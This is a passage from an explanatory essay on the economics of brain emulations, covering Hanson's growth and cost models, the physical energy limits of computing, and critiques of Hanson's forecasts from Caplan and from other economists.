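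The work of simulating a brain seems to divide well among computers at first. When Feng and colleagues ran their whole-brain model on four times as many nodes, it ran about 3.8 times faster. When they spread a half-size brain over eight times as many nodes, it ran only about 5.7 times faster, because the nodes spent more time waiting for messages. Brain signals take milliseconds to travel between regions, and the simulator uses that delay to send messages while it calculates. At a million times human speed, a one-millisecond delay shrinks to a nanosecond, in which light travels 30 centimetres. Engineers would then have to pack the hardware for a whole mind very tightly, so cost probably stops being proportional to speed somewhere beyond Hanson's factor of a million.

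An emulation can live on very little by running slowly. If a mind costs $14,000 a year to run at human speed, it costs $140 a year at a hundredth of that speed. Each year it experiences still costs $14,000, but that cost is spread over a hundred calendar years. With $2,800 invested at 5 percent, it could live on the interest indefinitely. Hanson expects retired emulations to live this way. He notes that instability in the surrounding civilisation would limit how long they last, since a century of experience at that speed would take ten thousand calendar years, and somebody would have to keep the machines running and honour the investment throughout.

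Memory limits how much money running a mind more slowly can save, because the mind needs the same storage at any speed. If storage cost $10 per terabyte a year (an invented price), 600 terabytes would cost $6,000 a year even for a mind that was switched off, and the retiree's $140 of processing would add little to the total. Hanson estimates that cost stays proportional to speed down to a millionth of human speed, which would require storage to be far cheaper relative to processing than in this example.

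### Landauer's limit

Ordinary computing also requires a minimum amount of energy, which the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. Erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin), T is the temperature measured from absolute zero, and ln 2 is about 0.69. At room temperature, around 300 kelvin, the limit is 2.9 × 10^-21 joules per bit. Near the boiling point of water, it is about a quarter higher.

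Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) derive the limit from two basic laws of physics in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and an erased bit has only one. Entropy measures the number of possible states on a logarithmic scale, so erasing the bit lowers the memory's entropy by k ln 2. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Adding heat Q to surroundings at temperature T raises their entropy by Q ÷ T, so Q must be at least kT ln 2. Because energy is conserved, the computer's power supply has to provide this heat.

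Ordinary chips erase information constantly. An AND gate, for example, outputs 0 for three of its four possible input pairs, so the inputs can't be recovered from a 0. In *Erik DeBenedictis on supercomputing* (2014), an interview published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, DeBenedictis, an engineer, explained that if engineers reduced a gate's waste to about kT, the lost information would add roughly another kT of heat. Getting below that would require a different kind of logic.

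Carlsmith used the same principle to set an upper limit on how much the brain computes. The brain runs on about 20 watts at body temperature, so it cannot erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If every operation that matters for thinking erases at least one bit, the brain performs at most that many of these operations a second.

If an emulation performed 10^15 operations a second and erased 10,000 bits in each, it would need 0.03 watts at Landauer's limit, the theoretical minimum energy for erasing a bit. That is about 1/60,000 of the 1,750 watts it would draw today.

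### Reversible computing

A reversible gate's inputs can be worked out from its outputs, so it need not erase anything. A program built from such gates accumulates intermediate results. To clear them, the computer copies out the final answer and then runs the calculation backwards, which returns its memory to the starting state. This takes about twice as many steps and requires extra memory for the intermediate results.

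Reversible logic saves energy only if the circuits also avoid turning the energy of each signal into heat, as an ordinary chip does. Michael Frank, an engineer who wrote an introduction to the subject in 2005, described physical mechanisms that recover and reuse this energy with an efficiency that can approach 100 percent. They have to work gradually, because pushing charge through a wire quickly loses more energy to resistance. In *A Future Of Pipes* (2013), a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson wrote that a gate in such hardware erases half as many bits per operation when it runs half as fast.

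However slowly the machine runs, it must still erase some bits. Bennett and colleagues point out that random physical errors accumulate, and correcting them eventually requires erasure. Messages also limit reversal, because a computer cannot run its calculations backwards past the point where it received a message unless the sender takes the message back. Hanson expects emulations to agree on a period within which they reverse the messages they have exchanged. They cannot reverse news from a world that has since changed, so an emulation must either store that news or spend energy erasing it.

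### Half for hardware, half for energy

Hanson's rule leads to a simple result about budgets. Suppose an operator runs N processors, each at speed s. The speed here is that of the hardware, since a slow mind can share fast hardware with others. The amount of computing done is

V = N × s

Each processor costs p to rent, including its space. Its energy and cooling cost q × s², because each operation uses energy in proportion to s, and the processor does s operations in each unit of time. The total cost is

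C = pN + qNs²

Dividing by V gives the cost of each operation:

C ÷ V = p/s + qs

Running faster spreads the rent over more operations, but makes each one use more energy. With p = 100 and q = 1, in arbitrary units, three speeds give:

| Speed | Hardware cost per operation | Energy and cooling cost per operation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 | 25 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | 20 | 25 |

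The cheapest speed is the one at which a small increase saves as much on rent as it adds to the energy bill. Setting the derivative, −p/s² + q, to zero gives p = qs². Here p is the rent on one processor and qs² is its energy and cooling bill, so each takes half the budget whatever the prices are. The best speed is √(p/q), and the cost per operation is 2√(pq). Hanson applied the same reasoning to physical space, predicting that cooling pipes would fill about half the volume of a city packed with computers.

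Ordinary chips do not have this trade-off, because each operation uses a roughly fixed amount of energy. If their hardware gets cheaper, energy becomes most of the cost. For both kinds of machine, the next table starts with hardware and energy each making up half the cost, then cuts the price of hardware tenfold twice.

| Price of a processor | Ordinary: hardware + energy | Energy's share | Reversible: hardware + energy | Energy's share |
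|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 + 10 = 20 | 50% | 10 + 10 = 20 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 + 10 = 11 | 91% | 3.2 + 3.2 = 6.3 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.1 + 10 = 10.1 | 99% | 1 + 1 = 2 | 50% |

The reversible operator responds to the first cut in hardware prices by renting 3.2 times as many processors and running each at about a third of its old speed. This saves energy, and the total cost of an operation falls by more than two thirds. The ordinary operator's cost falls by less than half, and further cuts barely reduce it.

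Energy is exactly half the cost only if the energy used per operation falls to zero as the machine slows. Unavoidable erasures, such as those for error correction, prevent this. Suppose they add a fixed energy cost of 1 to every operation. Energy is then 52 percent of the total cost at a processor price of 100 and 67 percent at a price of 1, and its share keeps rising as hardware gets cheaper. Reversible computing would then only delay the point at which energy dominates the cost, although a very low error rate could delay it for a long time.

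### Would ordinary chips reach the limit by 2035?

In the same 2013 post, Hanson repeated his forecast that the energy used per gate operation would fall to Landauer's limit "somewhere around 2035 or so". He argued that only reversible designs could make computing more energy-efficient after that.

In its TOP500 benchmark, the LineShine supercomputer used about 2 × 10^-11 joules per operation, nearly seven billion times the limit. A single gate is a fairer comparison, since one arithmetic operation takes thousands of gate switches and a good deal of data movement. An efficient gate uses around 10^-16 joules to switch, still some 35,000 times the limit. Closing that gap by 2035 would mean halving the energy about every seven months. In recent decades each halving has taken roughly two to three years, so even if that pace held, ordinary gates would not reach the limit before the 2050s. They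 may never reach it, because a chip's signals must be much stronger than the random motion of electrons to avoid errors.

The date matters less to the budget than Hanson's post implies. Running hardware slowly saves money once energy costs more than the hardware, however far the gates are from Landauer's limit. Energy still costs less than hardware. If an H100 followed Hanson's rule and its owner ran it at half speed, the $11,700 of other costs would double for the same work, while the electricity would fall from $2,300 to $1,150. The bill would rise from $14,000 to about $24,600. On these figures, hardware would have to become about five times cheaper relative to electricity before slowing down saved any money.

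## How fast such an economy could grow

Emulations can multiply only as fast as the economy can build their hardware and the factories and power stations needed to make and run it. World output now takes about two decades to double. Hanson has made two separate estimates of how fast an emulation economy could grow. In his growth model, output doubles about every 18 months. *The Age of Em* uses a doubling time of one month, but the evidence for that figure is much weaker.

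### Hanson's growth model

Hanson's *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* models output as depending on workers, computers, other capital (buildings, machines, education) and general technology, meaning the knowledge of how to get more from the same inputs. Each input's share measures how strongly output responds to it. If labour's share is 0.25, 1 percent more workers add 0.25 percent to output. Hanson's shares add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output, as would happen if land were scarce.

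At first, people do all the work and computers only help them. When hardware becomes cheap enough that running an artificial worker is as profitable as any other use of a computer, investors start building artificial workers.

When the economy grows steadily, its growth rate is

(growth of general technology + human labour share × human population growth + computer share × rate of computer price decline) ÷ (1 − other-capital share − computer share)

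The numerator adds up the sources of growth. Dividing by a denominator smaller than 1 accounts for reinvestment, since extra output pays for extra machines, which produce more output. When machines substitute for workers, labour's share of income becomes part of the computer share. Falling computer prices then add much more to growth, and the denominator shrinks.

Hanson chose values that he considered conservative. Labour's share is 0.25, other capital's 0.5 and computers' 0.02. Population grows 1.5 percent a year and technology 1 percent. Computer prices halve every two years, which is a continuous decline of 34.7 percent a year. (All the model's rates are continuous, so 45 percent growth means 57 percent more output after a full year.)

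Before: (1 + 0.25 × 1.5 + 0.02 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.02) = 4.3 percent a year

After: (1 + 0.27 × 34.7) ÷ (1 − 0.5 − 0.27) = 45 percent a year

Hanson also considered a world in which people still pay to be served by a real human, so humans keep a share of 0.05. The last two rows of this table show the results of his equation when computer prices fall more slowly.

| Case | Growth a year | Doubling time |
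|---|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Machines take all of labour's share | 45% | 18 months |
| Humans keep a share of 0.05 | 31% | 27 months |
| Machines take it all, computer prices halve every four years | 25% | 34 months |
| Machines take it all, computer prices stay the same | 4.3% | 16 years |

In IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson guessed that being able to make workers as fast as employers need them could by itself double or quadruple growth rates. On the shares above, the effect is smaller. If computer prices stayed fixed, growth would rise from 2.9 percent to 4.3 percent once machines could replace workers. Nearly all of the acceleration to 45 percent comes from the price of machine workers halving every two years.

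That price trend has held up fairly well. According to the 2025 paper *The Industrial Explosion* from Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years. But an emulation also needs energy. If energy prices stayed the same, the cost of running a mind on reversible hardware would fall only with the square root of the hardware price, so it would halve every four years. This is the 25 percent case. On ordinary chips, growth would gradually move towards the rate in the last row as energy became most of the cost.

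The model also requires a great deal of saving. In an economy growing at 45 percent a year, the interest rate would probably be near 50 percent. Capital other than computers earns half of all output, so at that interest rate it would be worth one year's output, and expanding it by 45 percent a year would take 45 percent of output. By the same reasoning, expanding the stock of computers would take another 25 percent. Owners would have to reinvest about 70 percent of output, whereas the world now invests roughly a quarter.

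When Hanson let technology improve with use instead of at a fixed rate, cutting the human share from 0.25 to 0.241 reduced the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there is no steady growth rate, and growth keeps accelerating. He kept to fixed rates to stay conservative. A forecast that changes so much when the human share moves by one hundredth of output would also not be much use.

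### Wages that halve every two years

In the model, an emulation's wage equals the rent on its hardware:

wage = (interest rate + rate of computer price decline) × price of the computer

A computer's rent has to cover its loss in value as well as the interest, because the owner could have waited and bought it for less. At 50 percent interest, a $15,000 computer would rent for about $12,700 a year. Two years later the same computer would cost $7,500 and rent for about $6,350.

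If the contract lawyer earns $60,000 when machines start to replace her, the 45 percent case develops like this:

| Years later | World output | Number of workers, human and emulated | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | $60,000 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 4.9 | $30,000 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 24 | $15,000 |
| 10 | 90 | 2,900 | $1,875 |

Output grows ninetyfold in ten years, but the number of workers grows 2,900-fold, so output per worker falls, in the same proportion as the wage.

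Hanson also built a version in which machines take over jobs gradually, starting with those where humans have the smallest advantage. Suppose that jobs are ranked by this advantage, and that it is three times as large three quarters of the way up the ranking as one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22 percent a year, machines go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. Human wages can keep rising until late in that process.

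Other economists have found the same rise and fall in wages. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a review by Trammell and Korinek (2023, revised 2025), describes a model by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh. In that model, as machines take over tasks, workers crowd into the few that remain, where plentiful machinery makes them more productive. Once machines can do everything, wages drop and then stagnate at a low level. Trammell and Korinek caution that the data used to set the model's numbers would fit other versions equally well, and some of these give a different final wage.

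How fast wages fall also depends on interest rates. In one of Trammell and Korinek's models, cheaper robots raise the return on all capital, so the rent on a robot falls more slowly than its price. The wage's growth rate equals the growth rate of technology minus the product of equipment's share and the growth rate of robot productivity. With Hanson's numbers that is 1 − 0.5 × 34.7, a fall of about 16 percent a year, so wages halve roughly every four years instead of every two.

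### Where the one-month doubling comes from

Hanson gave two reasons for the much faster growth in *The Age of Em*, in passages that Caplan reproduced on Econlib. The first is that some machines can nearly copy themselves. Engineers have built a 3D printer that can print about half of its own components in three days. The printer could copy itself in about a week if the other half took as long to make, or in five weeks if it took ten times as long. Hanson concluded that present manufacturing could reproduce itself within a few weeks to a few months.

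This calculation leaves out most of the economy. The printer needs plastic from a chemical plant and motors and chips from other factories, all of which have equipment that must be reproduced too. Freitas and Merkle's *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (2004) puts replication time at one to three months for solid printers and at months to a year for a machine shop or a modern industrial park.

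Hanson's second reason is a pattern in history. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, fitted curves to estimates of world output over two million years. He found that three eras of steady growth described the data well:

| Era | Doubling time | Speed-up over the era before |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

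If growth sped up by similar factors in the next era, the economy would double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. In his book, Hanson gives a range of a week to a month and settles on one month.

Two speed-ups are very little evidence for a forecast. The data for the earliest era are also thin, because the output figures come from population estimates that rely mostly on genetics for that period. Small changes in method also change the answer a lot. In an online post of June 1998, Hanson put the next doubling time between one month and four years. Fitting four eras instead of three gave a range of about two and a half weeks to four years. He preferred the three-era version partly because it fitted slightly better.

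His IEEE Spectrum article appears to contain an arithmetic error. He writes that growth sped up 60 to 250 times at each transition and that the economy now doubles about every 15 years, so the next doubling time would be a week to a month. Dividing 15 years by 60 to 250 gives three weeks to three months.

### The forecast for 2025

*Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* reports a median projection, based on Hanson's historical work, that the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. Instead, world output is still growing at around 3 percent a year. Trammell and Korinek report that an earlier set of tests for accelerating growth, updated to 2025, still showed no sign of it.

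The missed date doesn't count much against Hanson, because he had warned that his dates were unreliable. When he fitted the curves using only data up to 1900, they showed the industrial era taking over in about 2060 instead of 2020. Other readings of the pattern put the next transition around 2070 or as late as 2120.

A more serious problem is the 6.3-year doubling time for industry. Hanson thought growth rates were more predictable than dates, and explained the slower growth of the 1990s as a long transition that was still under way. In his fitted curve, the farming and industrial eras contribute equally in 2020, so growth that year should have been about 5.5 percent, halfway between their two rates. Instead, as Open Philanthropy notes, world output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019.

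If the industrial economy's doubling time is 19 years instead of 6.3, it grew about 48 times as fast as the farming economy. Speeding up growth from a 19-year doubling time by a factor of 48 to 246 would make the economy double every one to five months in the next era. Hanson's method, updated with what has happened since, therefore puts the book's figure at the fast end of the range.

### What doubling every month would take

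To double in a month, an economy has to build a second copy of all its capital in that month. Doubling in a month means a continuous growth rate of 69 percent a month. Even if nobody consumed anything and nothing wore out, new capital could not exceed output, so the capital stock could be worth at most 1 ÷ 0.69, or about 1.4 months of output. In rich countries today it is worth roughly three years of output, around 25 times as much. The same limit applies to energy equipment, which within about 1.4 months would have to generate as much energy as it took to build.

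Construction time tightens the limit. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, an unusually short time, but an economy that doubled monthly would grow about 45-fold in that time. If equipment took an average of three months to become useful, output would double three times in the meantime, so capital could be worth only an eighth as much as it could without the delay, or about five days of output.

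A reader of Econlib argued that the hardware, electricity and buildings that emulations need might well double in a month, but the economy would also have to make the steel, chip factories and mining equipment. *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) calculates how fast an economy could grow if it concentrated its output on whatever reproduces it fastest. It uses American data on what each of 398 industries buys from the others, and assumes that machines do all the work and that no other technology improves.

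Such an economy would double in 1.1 years if plants ran as intensively as they do now, and in 0.9 years at full production. If robots and computing cost ten times as much as expected, doubling at today's intensity would take just over two years. These figures assume that owners reinvest everything. At more ordinary rates of saving, doubling would also take about two years. *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts realistic construction delays at two to three months and finds that they slow growth but don't prevent it.

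These results come close to Hanson's, although the method is different. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, growth is fast because existing machinery no longer has to wait for human workers, whereas in Hanson's model it is fast mostly because computer prices fall. Cutting the doubling time from a year to a month would take much better physical technology. *The Industrial Explosion* also estimates that the number of robots built with current technology could double in about a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling. It suggests that the doubling time could fall to days or weeks, but only after later stages that include nanotechnology, machinery that builds things at a very small scale.

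### Caplan's objection and bottlenecks

Caplan called monthly doubling Hanson's "single craziest claim". He wrote that he would be amazed if an emulation economy even doubled the world's growth rate, and that world output would never double in a year. He argued that almost all fantastic claims are false, so this one needs far better evidence than a printer and a historical pattern. He also expected hundreds of bottlenecks, including zoning, regulation, scarce resources and any important task that emulations did badly and slow humans had to do.

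The first reason is a good argument against the one-month figure, but it is less convincing against faster growth in general, because growth once sped up by a factor of about 50. Hanson pointed out that forecasts of the earlier transitions would have seemed just as fantastic to people living before them. Caplan's limit also looks too low. Doubling the world's growth rate would bring it to about 6 percent a year, and China grew at nearly 10 percent for three decades, though it did so while adopting methods that other countries had already invented.

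*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) makes the bottleneck objection precise. Suppose a job is half thinking and half physical work, and machines speed up only the thinking. If every part of the job is essential, the physical half still takes as long as before. Hanson's model instead assumes fixed shares, so progress in one input can always make up for slow progress in another.

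| Speed-up in thinking | Gain in output with fixed shares | Gain if both halves are essential |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 times | 32 times | 2.0 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 1,000 times | 2.0 times |

Aghion and colleagues point out that computers have become about 10^11 times faster since the Second World War without speeding up economic growth. Power stations have improved only modestly, because the laws of thermodynamics limit how much of a fuel's heat they can turn into electricity.

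This objection is strongest against growth that comes from better thinking. An emulation economy could also grow by adding more of whatever was scarce, such as robot bodies and power stations, without improving them. Aghion and colleagues allow for this when machines can do all the remaining tasks cheaply. Erdil and Besiroglu weighed nine objections to very fast growth from AI, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They still thought high confidence in such growth was not warranted.

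### Inventions and natural resources

In Hanson's model, general technology grows 1 percent a year, although an economy with thousands of times as many workers would have far more researchers. Trammell and Korinek cite an estimate that 1 percent more research effort eventually raises technology by about a third of a percent. With Hanson's shares, 1 percent better technology raises output by 1 ÷ 0.23, or 4.3 percent, once owners have reinvested. So 1 percent more research yields about 1.4 percent more output, which can pay for 1.4 percent more research. Each increase in research could therefore pay for a larger one, and growth would keep accelerating until something else stopped it.

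By contrast, Jones, López-Salido and Philippon (2026), in *Is Growth Additive?*, found evidence that productivity has tended to rise by a constant amount each year, rather than a constant percentage, across countries and periods. If that continued, technology's growth rate would shrink as its level rose. This would make little difference to Hanson's basic result, because his equation gives 41 percent growth even with no improvement in general technology. But it would matter a great deal if computer prices followed the same pattern.

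Natural resources are the other likely limit on growth. Trammell and Korinek report that natural resources receive less than 5 percent of world income. If that share stayed at 5 percent while machines did all the work, 1 percent growth in technology would support 20 percent growth in output (1 ÷ 0.05), even if computer prices did not fall. But if a resource in fixed supply is essential to production, its share of income rises towards 100 percent as machines multiply, and growth slows to the rate at which people learn to use the resource more sparingly.

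Which of these happens depends partly on speed. Trammell and Korinek note that other inputs substitute poorly for energy and materials over short periods but much better over long ones. *The AI Industrial Explosion* finds that the extra cost of mining poorer metal ores would barely slow an economy that doubles every year, but that building enough capital by present methods to quadruple the economy would use up most of the world's remaining oil. Industry would have two years to replace that oil if the economy doubled every year, and two months if it doubled every month.

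## What the economy would make and who would buy it

An economy growing at 45 percent a year would use most of its output to grow further. In Hanson's growth model, owners would have to reinvest 70 percent, leaving 30 percent for consumption. In the United States today, consumer spending is about 70 percent of output, according to *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), a paper on how people could lose influence as AI replaces their labour. The typical product of an emulation economy would therefore be equipment, such as a processor or a cooling pump, and the typical buyer would be a firm.

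| Use of output | Examples | How statisticians would count it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and what surrounds it | Processors, chip factories, buildings, power stations, cooling | Investment |
| Knowledge | Software, chip designs, research | Mostly investment |
| Services between firms | Legal work, accounting, security | Intermediate goods, left out of the total |
| Consumption by emulations | Virtual surroundings, leisure, slow retirement | Consumption |
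| Consumption by human owners | Food, houses, travel, medical care | Consumption |

Very little of the new equipment would replace old equipment. The number of computers in Hanson's model grows by 80 percent a year, so if each one lasts five years, replacements make up less than 2 percent of sales. In an economy that had stopped growing, every sale would be a replacement.

Hanson thinks research and innovation would matter less to emulations than they do to us, though still a great deal, because their economy could grow by adding more of everything. He also expects them to write more efficient software. Programmers today waste computing power to save their own time, because their time costs far more than the computer's. An emulated programmer whose wage barely exceeded the rent on her hardware would spend longer making her programs run faster.

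### Von Neumann's growing economy

John von Neumann's *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945) describes an economy that uses all its output to produce more. Firms make goods mainly from each other's goods, as when steel mills use machines and machine makers use steel. Workers' necessities count as an input to what they make, like fuel for a furnace, and owners reinvest everything beyond that. Von Neumann assumed that workers and land were unlimited, and that doubling all of a process's inputs would double its output.

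Kurz and Salvadori (2004), in *Von Neumann, the Classical Economists and Arrow–Debreu*, trace this treatment of workers to economists such as David Ricardo, who in his simpler arguments assumed that the workforce would grow to meet any demand for labour at a fixed real wage. These economists in effect treated labour as a product, although no industry manufactured workers. An emulation economy would have such an industry, so the model would fit it better than it fits any economy that has existed.

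Suppose there are only two products, processors and electricity, and a mind uses up one processor and 10 megawatt-hours a year. A mind working in a processor factory makes 2.5 processors a year, and one working for a power company generates 100 megawatt-hours. (These figures are invented, and each mind's output already allows for its share of the factory.) An economy of 100 minds could then look like this:

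| | Minds | Processors used | Electricity used (MWh) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor factories | 80 | 80 | 800 | 200 processors |
| Power companies | 20 | 20 | 200 | 2,000 MWh |
| Whole economy | 100 | 100 | 1,000 | 200 processors and 2,000 MWh |

The output is exactly enough to run 200 minds the next year, so the economy doubles. It would grow more slowly with any other division of the workforce. If 70 minds made processors and 30 generated electricity, there would be 175 processors and 3,000 megawatt-hours, but only 175 minds could run and 1,250 megawatt-hours would go to waste. In von Neumann's model, a good that firms make too much of has a price of zero, so investors would soon stop paying anyone to make the surplus.

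The table also determines relative prices. Four fifths of the minds make processors, so processors account for four fifths of the cost of running a mind. If that cost is $10,000 a year, as it was for the contract lawyer, a processor sells for $8,000 and a megawatt-hour for $200. The processor factories spend $800,000 on running their minds and sell $1.6 million of processors. The power companies spend $200,000 and sell $400,000 of electricity. Both double their money in a year, so investors have no reason to move from one to the other, and the interest rate is 100 percent.

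The buyers of this $2 million of output are next year's 200 minds, who each need $10,000 of processors and electricity. It makes no difference whether they pay out of their wages or their employers pay for them.

Von Neumann proved a general version of this result for any number of goods and any number of ways to make them. A solution always exists, and the growth rate equals the interest rate. Both depend only on technology, which includes workers' necessities, so consumers' tastes have no other effect. QuantEcon's *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)*, an online lecture, includes a short program that finds the growth rate and prices from a list of what each process uses and makes. *The AI Industrial Explosion* applied a similar calculation to its 398 industries.

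Luxuries slow this economy's growth. If each mind insists on 10 percent more hardware and electricity than it needs, the $2 million of output supports 182 minds instead of 200, and growth falls from 100 to 82 percent.

Spending by owners, which the economist Michio Morishima added to the model in 1960, has a similar effect, as HET Website's *Von Neumann System with Consumption* explains. If the owners in the example spend 40 percent of their $1 million profit on music, the economy can run 40 musicians. That leaves 160 minds to work in the two industries, which then grow 60 percent a year. The growth rate is the interest rate multiplied by the fraction of profit that owners reinvest, as long as workers save nothing. If the owners spent all their profit, growth would stop, and half of all minds would work for the owners' enjoyment.

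The model leaves out scarce land and metals, which would eventually stop a real economy from growing this way. Hanson's growth model roughly accounts for them.

### Whether minds could make all their own inputs

The two-product economy needs no humans. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* that emulations, which he calls digital people, could also manage without humans. He divides the cost of more computing power into raw materials, design, manufacturing and energy. Emulations could do the design work without bodies. Robots that emulations design and direct could in principle do all the mining and manufacturing. Better designs and robot factories could also make solar panels far cheaper.

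Karnofsky accepts that emulations might do badly at jobs that depend on a human body or on meeting biological humans. But he thinks this would hardly slow the growth in the number of emulations, because jobs like nursing and hairdressing are not part of making computers.

His case is strongest for design and weakest for robots, where what is possible "in principle" still depends on solving many engineering problems. Even one step that machines couldn't do could limit output. If every thousand processors needed one human technician to repair the factory, output could grow only until the supply of technicians ran out, however many minds were available. Employers would then have to pay technicians very well or find a way to replace them.

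Karnofsky also points out that materials, energy and room are abundant beyond Earth, and that emulations could live anywhere a computer can run. That would bring von Neumann's assumption of unlimited land closer to the truth. Hanson is more doubtful about the near term, because travel would seem so slow to fast minds. A kilo-em who stayed awake for a six-month trip to Mars would experience it as 500 years. She could switch herself off during the trip, but her investors would still wait six months for any return.

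### What most of the workers would be doing

Even if an economy of emulated minds spent almost all its income on hardware and energy, most of its workers would not need to assemble chips or run power stations. In rich countries today, about 2 percent of workers grow food and about 15 percent design and make things. The rest move goods, keep accounts, teach, nurse, settle disputes and entertain each other, and without most of that work people would get much less of what they want.

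Similarly, the 80 minds in the processor factories would include the lawyers who write the supply contracts and the managers who schedule the work. Some would work for other firms that sell services to the factories. Those services would be intermediate goods, like the flour a bakery buys.

The comparison has limits, because many of today's service workers look after households. Emulations don't get ill or need meals, and training one emulation and copying it can replace teaching thousands of students. Most of the remaining service work would help firms organise themselves.

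### Plainer and shorter-lived goods

Hanson expects fast growth to make equipment less durable and single-use products more attractive, because it raises interest rates, which makes future use worth less today. If a building lasted forever and provided the same service every year, the service after its tenth year would account for 61 percent of its value today at 5 percent interest. At 50 percent, roughly the rate in Hanson's growth model, it would account for less than 2 percent, so hardly anyone would pay extra for a building that lasted longer than ten years.

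Hanson expects builders to put up cities quickly from modular units, connected in a lattice so that neighbouring buildings brace each other against the wind. These buildings would wear out sooner than ours and withstand earthquakes less well.

Hanson also expects less product variety and simpler products. Competition would push firms to focus on cost rather than novelty, and poor buyers have little money for goods that mainly express their personality. Each additional design must recover its own development cost, so making fewer designs is cheaper. Virtual goods should be a partial exception, since one artist's virtual garden costs almost nothing to copy. He expects that physical objects would look harsh and functional to anyone who saw them directly.

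High interest rates also discourage shipping. At 50 percent annual interest, a six-week voyage adds about 6 percent to the cost of the cargo. If the economy doubled every month, money tied up for six weeks could have grown 2.8-fold elsewhere, so few goods would be worth sending by sea. Hanson expects production to be very local because even a trip across a city would seem slow to fast emulations.

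### What emulations would buy for themselves

If wages are 10 percent above subsistence, as Hanson guessed, an emulation that costs $10,000 a year to run has $1,000 to spend as it likes. Much of what it wants would be cheap, because its surroundings are virtual. According to a 2009 reply to Hanson on Econlib, economics is about value rather than matter, so a shortage of atoms need not stop people from having what they want if they accept vivid virtual goods as substitutes. The writer thought these goods would not take much computing, because nobody cares whether the scenery is accurate at a microscopic level.

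Intelligent characters are the expensive part of a virtual world, and Hanson notes that filling a world with them would usually cost too much. A character with a human mind costs as much to run as the emulation it is entertaining, so $1,000 would hire a full-time companion for about five weeks a year. Emulations would mostly have to entertain each other in their own free time.

Free time also costs money, because a mind at rest occupies the same hardware as a mind at work. If an emulation works 12 hours of each day it experiences, half of its running cost goes to sleep and leisure. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander describes a way to avoid nearly all of that cost in his Slate Star Codex review of *The Age of Em*. One emulation takes a holiday every day. Each morning her employer makes a thousand copies of her, works them for 24 hours and deletes them. Every copy remembers a life of constant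 holidays, yet 99.9 percent of the minds running at any moment are at work. Alexander assumes that some capable people would agree to this.

Retirement would be the largest personal purchase for most emulations that are not spurs. Hanson thinks minds become inflexible after a few centuries of experience and can no longer compete with younger ones. Emulations could afford to retire by running slowly or by pooling their savings. Alexander imagines thousands of copies combining their savings and then ending all but one, chosen at random. At 5 percent interest, it takes $200,000 to cover a running cost of $10,000 a year forever. A thousand copies saving $200 each could therefore keep one running at full speed, but each would have only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being that copy.

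### What human owners would buy

Humans who owned shares or land could buy much more, and more of what they bought would be physical, since people need food and houses. At first they could easily use all the output left for consumption. The world now produces about $14,000 per person a year. Ten years of growth at 45 percent would make output ninety times as large, and if humans received the entire 30 percent that Hanson's model leaves for consumption, the average person would have about $380,000 a year. After another ten years of the same growth, the average would be more than $30 million.

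Some of that money could buy the services of minds. At a running cost of $10,000 a year, $10, the price of a meal, would run a mind for about nine hours. If running costs halved every two years, $10 would pay for a year after two decades. Well before then, ordinary human consumption would probably be a small part of the economy. Owners would have to find grander things to buy, reinvest more, or let emulations have a larger share.

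### The fear that nobody could afford to buy anything

Several recent papers warn that automation could leave firms without enough customers. In *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026), firms replace workers with AI, the workers spend less, and other firms respond to lower sales by replacing their own workers. It uses the term "Ghost GDP" for output that appears in the national totals but generates income for fewer wage earners. In *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026), each firm chooses how many tasks to automate. Workers spend a larger share of their income on the industry's product than owners do, so moving income from workers to owners reduces the industry's sales.

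Both papers are about human workers who lose their jobs, but the same objection could apply to an economy of emulations on subsistence wages. The usual reply is that buying equipment is also demand. An owner who spends a dollar on a processor pays the factory a dollar, just as a shopper would. In the two-product economy, everything sells even though the owners spend nothing on themselves.

Demand can fall short when owners want to save but see nothing worth building, which is unlikely while each new machine earns 50 percent a year. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that if robots earned such high returns, outside investors would invest heavily, and the number of robots could grow faster than their own earnings could pay for, until the market was saturated.

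Owners would still have to be willing to save a great deal. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models "artificial labour", which does a worker's tasks but can be accumulated and owned by investors like a machine. It examines when the savings of people other than workers are enough to maintain and expand production. In Hanson's model, owners of computers and other capital receive 77 percent of output, and investment takes 70 percent. If everyone else spent all their income, those owners would have to reinvest about nine tenths of theirs. If they preferred to spend more, there would be less capital and more consumption, but no shortage of customers.

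The transition is more worrying. Restaurants and car makers could lose customers within months of large layoffs, while new chip factories take years to build. A slump in the meantime seems quite possible, even if the later economy had no trouble selling what it made.

### Alexander's ascended economy

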